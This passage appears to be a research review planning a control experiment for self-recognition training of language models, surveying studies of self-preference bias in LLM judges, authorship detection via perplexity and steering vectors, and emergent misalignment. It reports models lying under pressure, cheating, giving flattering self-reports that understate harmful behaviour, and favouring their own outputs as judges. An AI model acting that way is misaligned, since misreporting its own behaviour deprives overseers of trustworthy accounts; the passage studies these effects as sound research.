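Assigning an identity in a prompt has much clearer effects. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word in a list of positive and negative words. A score of 1 means the model always paired its own name with the positive words and the rival's with the negative ones, and 0.5 means no preference.

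On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored 0.98 against Gemini and 0.90 against Claude. Through OpenAI's programming interface (API), where no system prompt told it what it was, its preference disappeared. The researchers then added a line to the prompt with either the model's true identity or the rival's:

| Model and rival | No identity given | True identity | Rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
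| GPT-4o against Gemini | 0.527 | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 0.513 | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | – | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | – | 0.895 | 0.118 |

Three of the four preferences reversed under the false identity, and the fourth nearly vanished. The pattern also appeared when the rival was Kingo, an invented model, so the preference can't depend entirely on reputation. In another version of the task, the models matched the names with words like "me" and "mine" or "they" and "theirs". GPT-4o's association of "me" with GPT over Gemini fell from 0.98 to 0.06 when the prompt called it Gemini.

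The assigned identity also affected more practical judgements, though only slightly. When assigned the name ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When assigned the name Gemini, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12 respectively.

A model might just be playing the role the prompt assigns. To test this, Lehr and colleagues told the models to be neutral and unbiased, which left Gemini's preferences unchanged and only slightly weakened GPT-4o's. This doesn't rule out role-play, because a model can try to be fair and still stay in character. Lehr and colleagues also found that models with no assigned identity associated "me" with positive words. An existing link between "me" and "good" would explain why a preference can move so easily to whatever name the prompt supplies.

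If this result carries over from prompts to training, a reversed-label learner that called itself Gemini should also come to favour Gemini's name and perhaps its developer. A habit of picking Gemini's style would not easily explain that shift, since the word task contains none of Gemini's writing. The matched other-model arm should not show the shift, even though its messages constantly mention Gemini. When Lehr and colleagues used the prompt "You are not ChatGPT", the name alone did not make the models prefer GPT, and they often favoured the rival more strongly.

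The training arms only imply an identity, so their effects are likely to be much weaker than those of a prompt that states one. Tests after training should therefore leave the learner's name out of the system prompt. Otherwise the model could answer "Who are you?" correctly by repeating the name it was given, which could hide any change from training. The word task might detect smaller changes than "Who are you?" because its scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A leading question might also detect smaller changes. When asked through the API which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0.

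### Well-known names

Any arm that names a model also brings in the learner's existing associations with that name. Bai and colleagues had ten models write equal shares of 1,000 short texts of about 100 words and 1,000 longer ones of about 500. Each model then tried to identify the author of every text from a list of all ten. The GPT and Claude families had written 40 percent of the texts but received 94.0 percent of the guesses for the short texts and 97.7 percent for the long ones. About one guess in ten was right, which is chance level.

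The written reasoning of four of the models suggests why. It often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and associated good writing with these families. Some reasoning traces also described Chinese models as likely to have stylistic limitations, and GPT-5 dismissed the name "gpt-5" as fake on the grounds that no such model existed yet.

A learner with these beliefs would answer "Which summary did GPT write?" and "Which summary did GLM write?" very differently for the same pair of summaries. It might choose the better summary for GPT and the worse one for GLM. The learner would then start with a different loss in each arm and learn different things, and the choice of target model could affect the results more than whether the target was the learner itself. Researchers can check for this before training by asking the learner about the same pairs using several model names.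 A neutral label such as "Model K" avoids the problem, but researchers can't use an arm with that label to test how the learner responds to a name it already knows.

The same beliefs complicate the reversed-label prediction. If Qwen attributes Gemini's summaries to GPT, training it to claim them might lead it to identify itself as GPT. Searching its answers for "Qwen" would then show only that they were wrong, and searching for "Gemini" would find nothing. It would be better to ask the learner before training who wrote the target's texts, then count every name it gives for itself after training. GLM's results are consistent with this explanation. It claimed to have written nearly half of all the texts in a yes-or-no test, and Bai and colleagues suggest that it did so because it often took itself for Claude and associated Claude with good writing.

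Self-recognition training may also remove a model's reluctance to claim text as its own, which has no counterpart in the other-model arm. Four of the ten models almost never said that a text was theirs, and GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship when it was uncertain. Developers may have trained some models not to recognise themselves, a possibility that Bai and colleagues raise but could not test. In the individual format, a model could improve by becoming more willing to say "yes". That change would be specific to the self, but it wouldn't require the model to know itself any better. The pairwise format largely avoids this problem because the model has to claim one of the two texts.

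### Are self-reports about the model?

*Strangers to Themselves* compared models' self-reports with their behaviour on nine evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. It tested nine models, three of them both with and without written reasoning.

In the test of sycophancy, for instance, a model correctly answers exam questions in many subjects, and a user then insists that a different answer is right. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each subject, asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between predictions and behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the true rates, and 0 that they were unrelated. These are the averages over all models and evaluations:

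| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, after seeing its results in other situations | +0.19 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, with the same questions, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | +0.35 |
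| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about "capable AI agents in general", though the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance. The +0.35 is a less fair comparison because averaging several models' predictions cancels out some of their individual errors. A more direct check found that each model's predictions correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the models had been drawing on knowledge of themselves, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

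Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, so only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in the exam test was specific to a model. On some of the tests with tools and long conversations, that share was as high as 97 percent. Someone looking for an effect on self-knowledge should choose behaviours with a high model-specific share, because success where that share is low may show only that the model knows how AI models usually behave.

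The word "you" had one consistent effect, which was to lower predicted rates on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. With only a description to go on, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When asked what they would do, they often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and predicted a rate of exactly zero, whereas they answered the question about AI agents by estimating how often the behaviour occurs.

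After self-recognition training, Qwen might give a lower estimate of how often it would lie. Asking it the same question about AI agents in general would show whether its estimate had changed for all AI models. If only the estimate for itself had fallen, the training might have made Qwen's self-description more flattering but no more accurate. The lower estimate would count as better self-knowledge only if it were also closer to how often Qwen actually lies.

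### When training moves the behaviour

Qwen's actual behaviour may also have changed, so it needs to be measured again. *Strangers to Themselves* ran into this problem when it fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the measured rate, such as "83".

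The tests used kinds of questions that the training had left out. A model's gap was how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no", so a model that always said "yes" would have a gap of 1. All four models became much better at predicting their own gaps, but the training also changed the gaps themselves, by 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.12 for Qwen2.5 72B, 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The same weights produce both the prediction and the behaviour, so training that adjusts one can easily change the other.

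Suppose a model says "yes" to 60 of 100 questions and learns to predict 60. If the training also makes it say "yes" more often, it might now say it 75 times. Its prediction would match the old record but be 15 too low for its current behaviour. Training it again on the new count could change its behaviour once more. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem because the process settles only when the model's behaviour after a round of training still matches the record used in that round.

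Self-recognition training uses no such record, but its effects on misalignment show that it can still change behaviour. Researchers would need to measure behaviour and self-reports in both arms before and after training, then compare each self-report with the same model's behaviour at that stage. If they remeasured behaviour only in the self-recognition arm, its reports might look more accurate only because the other arm's reports were being compared with outdated measurements.

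Even with fresh measurements, a model's self-reports can become more accurate simply because training has made the model easier to predict. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. Predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that might reflect self-knowledge. The four models showed no consistent gain on the tests of sycophancy or exam performance. Both arms of the control would need the same subtraction.

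There is also little reason to expect self-recognition training to make self-reports more accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* trained models on a task closer to self-reporting, predicting a feature of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46 to 74 percent on new kinds of prompts, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Recognising a finished summary seems even less related to knowing how often one gives in to pressure.

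### Self-assessment after harmful training

Harmful training changes behaviour far more than these experiments did, and two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether models' self-reports reflect that change. The studies share an author and much of their method, but one used GPT-4.1 and the other mainly Qwen.

Vaugrante and colleagues trained the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. With the three originals, this gave 15 models. To measure harmfulness, they collected ten responses to each of 320 provocative prompts, had GPT-4.1 rate them, and kept the most harmful response to each prompt. The models also rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. In a less direct version of this self-assessment, the models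 answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Averaged over the three sizes, the results were:

| Training | Harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

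The original models had an average harmfulness of 0.07. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79, which Vaugrante and colleagues take as evidence that models are aware of how their behaviour has changed. But the self-reports matched behaviour less closely after the corrective trivia training, when the models described themselves as mostly harmless while their worst responses remained fairly harmful. The mini and nano versions account for most of this gap. The researchers acknowledge that a model may learn to describe itself as misaligned without examining itself.

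*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* trained Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six harmful datasets and found that the models' self-reports matched their behaviour for only three of them. In 150 trials, each model chose whether it more closely resembled a described aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned system 96 to 100 percent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time, but over ten responses per question, they gave at least one harmful response to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the questions, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division, though less sharply.

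The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The three Qwen models that chose the aligned system still rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from aligned to misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.36 after training on insecure code, on a similar scale from harmless to harmful. Both studies found a partial shift after training on code, but Qwen's shift didn't show when the models had to choose between two descriptions. An experiment with self-recognition training should ask for both a rating and a choice, since either alone could give a misleading result.

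The Qwen study also asked its models which of two responses they would be more likely to give. One was the model's own, and the original Qwen had written the other to be harmful if the first was harmless, and vice versa. The model trained on insecure code picked its own response 97 percent of the time when that response was harmless but only 14 percent of the time when it was harmful. The model trained on risky financial advice picked its own response 99 percent of the time when it was harmful and did no better than chance when it was harmless. Each model seems to have chosen the response that fitted its description of itself, or at least to have favoured the same kind of text whatever the question. In self-recognition training, the learner could therefore use a difference in tone or caution between its own text and its opponent's as a shortcut, just as it could use a difference in quality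 or length.

Self-reports can also change when behaviour doesn't. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* trained Qwen on 600 examples in which an AI assistant claims to be conscious, then on harmful advice. Compared with harmful advice alone, this raised the model's self-assessed misalignment but hardly affected how often it gave harmful responses. When the consciousness training came after the harmful advice, it reduced both. Examples in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful responses by a similar amount, so the claim of consciousness probably didn't cause that reduction. Both datasets have the assistant describe itself as an AI, which may have been enough to restore its usual character.

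Tagade and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction, from self-reports to behaviour. They asked a misaligned GPT-4.1 about itself and trained the original GPT-4.1 on its answers. The newly trained model became slightly more misaligned than the one that had supplied the answers. Training on the original model's self-reports had no similar effect. The misaligned model's answers may have carried hidden traces of that model unrelated to their subject. Training on its answers to questions about other things would help show whether the subject mattered.

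The most informative self-reports for comparing the control's arms would concern a behaviour on which the learner and the target clearly differ. Suppose that Qwen gives in to pressure much more often than Gemini. If reversed-label training made Qwen mistake itself for Gemini, it might report giving in less often while behaving as before. After matched other-model training, its answers about Gemini might change, but its answers about itself should not. This prediction depends on Qwen's knowledge of Gemini, which may be poor. When *Strangers to Themselves* had six models predict one another's exam results by name, the average correlation was +0.15, about the same as the +0.16 for predictions under a model's own name. Researchers should therefore ask Qwen about Gemini before training and compare any later change in its self-reports with those answers.

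## Does a model have a cue to its own text that it lacks for another's?

Qwen's own probabilities produced its summaries, so it can usually predict them easily. This distinguishes them from Gemini's and Claude's summaries independently of quality, length or reputation. It could help Qwen in the self-recognition arm even if Qwen has no concept of itself, but may not help in the matched other-model arm, where another model generated the target text.

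### Measuring how predictable a text is

The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it before reading it. The training loss uses the same formula. With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats, so a token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11 nats and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30 nats.

Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprise per token. Suppose Qwen gives three tokens of its own summary probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The average surprise is 0.34 nats and the perplexity is 1.4. If Qwen gives three tokens of Gemini's summary probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 1.30 nats and the perplexity is 3.7, as if Qwen had been choosing between 3.7 equally likely tokens each time.

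Entropy measures the model's uncertainty before the next token arrives. It is the average surprise over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*. If Qwen gives "weeks" a probability of 0.9 and "months" 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats, whichever word follows. If it gives each word 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats.

A model writes by sampling from these probabilities, so likely tokens turn up often in its own text. Other authors' text is usually more surprising to it, but a blander writer's text can be less surprising than its own. If Qwen opens 60 percent of its summaries with "The" and 40 percent with "A", its average surprise at its own openings is 0.67 nats, but its surprise at the openings of an author who always writes "The" is only 0.51 nats. A passage that Qwen memorised in training can also be less surprising to it than its own text.

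### Choosing the less surprising text

Suppose now that Qwen's surprise is always close to 0.5 nats per token for its own summaries, 0.8 for Gemini's and 1.1 for Claude's. Here is what would happen if it picked the less surprising summary in every pair:

| Arm | Target | Opponent | Qwen picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Qwen (0.5) | Claude (1.1) | Qwen's | Always right |
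| Matched other-model | Gemini (0.8) | Claude (1.1) | Gemini's | Always right |
| Matched other-model | Claude (1.1) | Gemini (0.8) | Gemini's | Always wrong |

With Gemini as the target, Qwen could learn to choose the less surprising text without seeing any of its own. If it then applied this rule when judging quality, it would favour its own summaries, because they are the least surprising to it. Self-preference would rise in both arms, just as it could if both had the same single opponent. With Claude as the target, training would reward choosing the more surprising text, and self-preference might fall. The choice of target could therefore reverse the result of the control.

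Researchers can guard against this by balancing the pairs for how predictable each text is to the learner before fine-tuning, as they would for length and quality. This is possible even in the self-recognition arm, because a model's own text is not always the more predictable of the two. However, balancing this way favours the learner's less typical summaries.

### Whether the cue is there to read

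How well perplexity identifies a model's own text depends on what the model has read beforehand. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, compared four small models' summaries of 8,192 BBC articles with human summaries. When a model also read the original prompt, a randomly chosen summary of its own had lower perplexity than a randomly chosen human one between 97 and nearly 100 percent of the time. Without the prompt, the figure was between 32 and 52 percent, no better than chance. Ministral 3 8B scored lowest because it generally assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries, which may have been in its training data. Self-recognition training normally includes the article or request, so the model being trained would have much of the context that makes perplexity a useful cue.

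Ardoin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The classifier scored above 98 percent on the same measure, even without the prompt, so the activations contain evidence about authorship that perplexity alone doesn't capture. But because the other texts were all written by people, the classifier may have detected machine writing in general.

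*From Simulation to Enaction* compared five models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. Llama also had lower entropy on its own text in the user's turn and without chat formatting, but the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no such gap on the same texts.

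The gap grew with model size, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. The abstract gives a much larger effect, an entropy three to four times lower across model sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the near-zero gap in the smallest models.

The gap also depended on training. The researchers tested OLMo 3 32B at four stages and found no gap in the base model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text in the assistant's turn, but higher entropy in the other formats. Training on human or automated preferences then gave it lower entropy on its own text in every format, and a final stage of reinforcement learning widened the gap. For a learner that had gone through only the supervised stage, low entropy could therefore be a sign of its own text in the assistant-tag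 format but of another model's text in the user-tag format.

Personas changed the size of the effect without removing it. When the researchers told all five models to be a pirate, or all five to be a scientist, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. They also had Llama write under eight personas and read that text under each persona. Entropy was generally lowest when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant. This cue could therefore be weaker in the self-recognition arm if the system prompt gives the learner one role when it writes and another when it reads.

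### Whether models use it

A model can have a useful cue and not use it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, tested this on summaries and continuations of existing texts. They compared the chat model with its base version, using about 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the experiments on summaries and self-preference.)

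When shown two texts at a time, the chat model could tell its own text from human text in all four datasets, and from other AI models' text in all but one. But its text was often longer than the other text. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the chat model could still tell its own text from human text, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell it from other AI models' text. The exception was text from the base model, which was sometimes incoherent. The chat model may therefore have recognised a style that many assistants share.

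The base model failed the paired test. It did worse with untrimmed news summaries than with trimmed ones, partly because it attributed its own summary to someone else when that summary was the longer one. Both the base and chat models could detect the difference in length, but only the chat model connected it to the right author. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model learned what its own output looks like, including its length, while being trained as an assistant.

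The same difference appeared when the models judged one text at a time. The researchers counted how often a model gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own text than to the human alternative:

| Dataset | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail highlights | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Dolly (Wikipedia tasks) | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| SAD continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

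The chat model's results were significantly above chance on every dataset except Dolly, and none of the base model's were.

Perplexity explained very little of this. On the continuations, the chat model's own text had a lower perplexity than the human text in 99 percent of pairs, so always choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been right almost every time. Yet the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's answers was −0.04, and it did not exceed 0.16 in any of the comparisons.

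*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports a different kind of counterexample, in which Llama 3.1 70B had very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence but almost never claimed to have written them. Entropy did help to predict which of the model's personas wrote summaries that the default Assistant would claim as its own. The Assistant claimed a persona's summaries less often when its entropy on them was higher relative to the persona's own, with a correlation of −0.81 across 22 personas. It gave the librarian's summaries a 0.89 probability of being its own and the pirate's 0.05.

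An intervention in the same study suggests a causal role for entropy, though a complicated one. Researchers can steer a model by adding a chosen pattern of numbers, called a vector or direction, to its activations. Steering along a direction associated with low entropy made the model label nearly every summary as its own, whether it or a person had written it, and steering the opposite way made it reject nearly every one. But when the researchers steered only the tokens of the summary, strong steering in either direction made the model reject its own summaries. If the model had relied only on how predictable the summary was, the two directions should have had opposite effects.

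None of these models received self-recognition fine-tuning. A rule that a model ignores before fine-tuning can still lower the loss during it, so the fine-tuned model needs its own test. Researchers could give it pairs in which its own text is the less predictable one. If its accuracy fell well below 50 percent on those pairs, it would be choosing the more predictable text.

A model can also have a cue to another author's text, but it must have learned that author's style from somewhere. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to rate their familiarity with individual writers from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right author for about 58 to 61 percent of texts by writers they rated 3, compared with 1 to 4 percent for writers they rated 0. If Qwen has read enough text that it knows to be Gemini's, it could use that knowledge in the other-model arm. If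 the target were instead called "Model K", Qwen would have to learn its style entirely from the training pairs.

### A direction for authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for the part of the network that turns a text's features into a claim of authorship. They took 290 pairs of texts, one by the chat model and one by a human, in which the model had classified both correctly as its own or not. They subtracted the model's average activations for the human texts from those for its own texts. They then removed the parts associated with replies such as "A", "B", "Yes" and "No", and with words such as "I" and "he", so that the result would not just encode the form of the answer.

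The vector was most effective around layer 16, halfway through the network. At the right strength, adding it made the model say it had written every test text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them, whoever the author was. Removing the vector from the activations reduced claims of authorship from about 50 percent to under 30 percent and had no effect on unrelated questions, so the model must have been relying on this direction to some extent even without steering.

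The researchers also applied the vector only to the words of a candidate text, leaving the activations at the answer unchanged. In the paired test, this made the model switch its answer to that text. The vector evidently does more than push the model towards the word "me", because the answer in the paired test doesn't include that word.

The vector also affected identity answers. One question described Optimus Prime as a Tesla robot and asked whether that was the model or someone else. The model normally answered "someone else", but it chose "I am" when the vector was added. When the vector was subtracted, it denied being LLaMA. Self-recognition training that changes this direction could therefore affect identity answers, although steering is a much stronger intervention than training on pairs of summaries.

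Steering shows that a direction can change a model's answer, but not that the direction represents that model as distinct from all others. Ackerman and Panickssery built their direction by contrasting the model's text with human text. The passages that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. That pattern fits "written by a helpful assistant" as well as "written by me", so Claude's text might activate the direction almost as strongly as Llama's. Most of the evidence about style must also lie outside this direction, because the researchers found that removing it from the candidate texts themselves lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer in only 53 to 58 percent of trials, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

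### Intended and inserted text

While a model is producing a reply, another possible cue is what it was about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use this cue. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word such as "bread" as the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

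Lindsey repeated the test after adding a vector for the inserted word to the model's activations while it read the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. A vector for a different word did not have this effect, nor did the right vector when added after the inserted reply. The model appears to have compared the word with its activations from before the reply. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

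*From Simulation to Enaction*, which Lindsey co-wrote, found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers inserted the opening of an answer about a specific topic, such as haggis, after a question that asked only for "a food". On the five kinds of question where Llama reliably detected this, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had inserted the opening. They then replaced its stored activations for the question with those from a question about haggis, so that its apparent plan matched the inserted text. The probability fell to 0.16 for one kind of question and below 0.01 for the other four. Changing only the part of the activations related to entropy and surprise made no difference. Llama's explicit report of inserted text therefore seems to use a different mechanism from the one that lowers its entropy on its own text.

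Qwen lacks this cue for Gemini's text because it never planned to write that text. The cue is also mostly missing from self-recognition training, because the learner reads a finished text from an earlier conversation. An assistant-tag example could restore part of the cue by repeating the original request, which might lead the learner to form a similar plan again. St. Amand and colleagues found that untrained models were less accurate in that format, so they don't seem to benefit much from it.

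### Do judges reward predictable text?

Predictability could also affect self-preference directly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested eight judges using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two models' responses and a human vote. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with the human vote in 94.5 percent of the cases where people had preferred its own response, but in only 42.5 percent of the cases where they had preferred the other one.

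Wataoka and colleagues then compared the verdicts of six open models with the difference in perplexity between the responses. Four of the models favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, those four chose the more predictable response about equally often whether or not it was their own. The researchers conclude that self-preference is a preference for familiar text, which includes a model's own.

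That conclusion is weakest for GPT-4, because its perplexities were unavailable. The analysis is also correlational, and predictable responses may have other qualities that judges like more than people do. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preferences and relative perplexity when the two answers were in different languages. The judge's bias towards English remained when the difference in perplexity was the same.

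A study from September 2026 tested whether training as an assistant gives a judge this taste. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model to finished assistant. The models wrote very short stories at each stage and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The analysis fitted this equation to each judge's choices:

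probability of choosing *x* over *y* = *a* + *b* × (surprise at *x* − surprise at *y*) + *c* × (difference in log length)

A negative *b* means the judge favours the more predictable story. When the judge was asked which story was better, *b* went from −0.057 to −0.069 in OLMo-2 and from +0.024 to +0.076 in Zephyr, so only OLMo-2 moved in the expected direction, and the change was slight. Training had a much clearer effect on the writing. The trained models' stories had lower surprisal per token under the other family's base model, by 7 to 9 percent for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 percent for Zephyr.

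Nik Khah and Bahreini estimate that training increased the preference for the more predictable story by at most about 5 percentage points, even in pairs with unusually large differences in surprise. Their stories came from only ten prompts, and each pair combined stories from different stages of training, so judges may have been responding to other changes in the writing. No judge read stories from its own model family. The result suggests that ordinary assistant training doesn't have to create a strong preference for predictable text, but given these limits it doesn't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who studied fully trained judges.

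Self-recognition training differs because it can reward that choice directly. To test whether it does, researchers could add a term for the learner's own text to the equation and fit it to the quality judgements of both arms, before and after training. They should include pairs that contain none of the learner's text and keep using the original learner's surprise scores, so the measure stays fixed. If *b* became more negative, the learner would have developed a stronger preference for predictable text by any author. If the new term grew, the learner would have developed a stronger preference for its own text, beyond what predictability explains.

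### Comparing the two arms inside the network

Behaviour alone may not show whether the training arms taught the learner the same thing, so it would help to compare what changed inside the network. This comparison is only a proposal. The nearest evidence is a remark in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* that Llama 3.1 70B's mechanisms for recognising itself and famous human authors shared several features, including where in the network the answer appeared, but the paper gives no measurements of the overlap.

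Researchers could start by computing a direction in activation space for each arm. After training, they would show the self-recognition learner single texts by Qwen and by the opponents, ask "Did you write this?", and subtract its average activations for the opponents' texts from those for Qwen's. They would do the same in the other arm with Gemini's texts and "Did Gemini write this?". They would need to remove the parts of each direction that encode "yes" and "no", as Ackerman and Panickssery did, and also the parts that encode the words "you" and "Gemini".

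Cosine similarity would measure how closely the two directions align. In a network with 4,096 activations per layer, two random directions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.2 would be well above chance, though the directions would still be mostly different. Comparing directions from two runs of the same arm with different random seeds would show how high the similarity could realistically be.

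The next step is to swap the directions, adding each one to the learner from the other arm:

| Direction added | Question | If both arms taught a general matching skill | If self-recognition taught something specific to the self |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the other-model arm | Did you write this? | More "yes" answers | Little change |
| From the self-recognition arm | Did Gemini write this? | More "yes" answers | Little change |
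| From the other-model arm | Who are you? | Little change | Little change |
| From the self-recognition arm | Who are you? | Little change | Possibly a different answer |

Unrelated yes-or-no questions would show whether a direction only made the learner agree more often. Removing each direction is also important, because adding one can produce an answer that the network would normally reach through a different computation. If removing the Gemini direction reduced self-recognition as much as removing the self direction did, the two skills would depend on much of the same computation.

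LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged in both arms, so researchers could also exchange the learned corrections between them. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, evidence about a text's style appeared in the early layers and became a decision around layer 16. A hybrid model could take its early-layer corrections from the other-model arm and the rest from the self-recognition arm. If it recognised its own text better than both the untrained model and a hybrid with no early-layer corrections, training on Gemini's text would have taught those layers something useful for self-recognition. Researchers should first try the same exchange between two runs of the self-recognition arm, because corrections from separate runs may not work together even when both learned the same task.

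## When do equal or unequal shifts settle the matter?

Comparing the two arms starts with a subtraction. The shift in an arm is the learner's score on some outcome after training minus its score before, and the self-specific effect is the difference between the two shifts:

self-specific effect = shift in the self-recognition arm − shift in the matched other-model arm

Both arms start from the same learner, so its original score cancels out and the effect is the difference between the two trained models' scores. Researchers still need the original score to tell whether either arm's score changed and how much it could have changed.

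### Two measures of self-preference

Each arm needs one score for identity answers but two for self-preference, because training could raise the learner's preference for its own text or for text by the model it is trained to recognise. These are the same text in the self-recognition arm but different texts in the control arm.

Suppose again that Qwen is the learner and Gemini the outside target. After training, Qwen judges its own text and Gemini's text separately against responses by models that neither arm used. (If it compared the two directly, a rise for one would always be a fall for the other.) Here are three invented results, given as changes in how often Qwen chose each text:

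| Invented result | Self-recognition arm, Qwen's text | Other-model arm, Qwen's text | Other-model arm, Gemini's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms favour Qwen's text | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Each arm favours its own target | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Only the self-recognition arm shifts | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows mean different things, although a researcher could describe either as "the same shift in both arms". In the first, training to tell authors apart made Qwen favour its own text, even when that training involved only other models. In the second, Qwen came to favour whichever text it had been rewarded for choosing during training.

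If the researcher applies the formula only to Qwen's text, the effect is 0 in the first row and 0.25 in the other two, so the second row looks self-specific. If the researcher instead uses the formula to compare the two targets, the first row looks self-specific and the second doesn't. Only the third row gives 0.25 both ways. Both differences must therefore be positive to support a claim about self-preference.

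### When is a small difference no difference?

Real results will be less clear. In another invented example, researchers train five copies of the learner per arm, each with a different random seed. Preference for the learner's own text rises by an average of 0.25 in the self-recognition arm and 0.22 in the other-model arm, with a standard deviation of 0.06 within each arm.

The estimated effect is 0.03. Its standard error is 0.06 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.038. With ten runs in two groups, a 90 percent interval extends 1.86 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.04 to 0.10.

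The interval includes zero, so the experiment hasn't shown a difference between the shifts. It hasn't shown that they are equal either, because the data would also fit a difference of 0.10, which is two fifths of the shift in the self-recognition arm. A noisy experiment will often miss even a large difference.

Equivalence testing deals with this by requiring evidence for equality. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.05, they use one to check whether the data rule out a difference of −0.05 or lower, and the other to check whether the data rule out a difference of 0.05 or higher. The shifts count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. At the usual 5 percent level, this happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.05 and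 0.05.

In the example, the first test succeeds (*p* ≈ 0.03) and the second fails (*p* ≈ 0.31). The experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If the true effect were zero and the runs were equally variable, the researchers would need about 25 seeds per arm for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating equivalence. With 50 seeds per arm and the same averages, the interval would run from about 0.01 to just under 0.05. The experiment would then show both a difference and equivalence, because the effect would be real but smaller than the margin.

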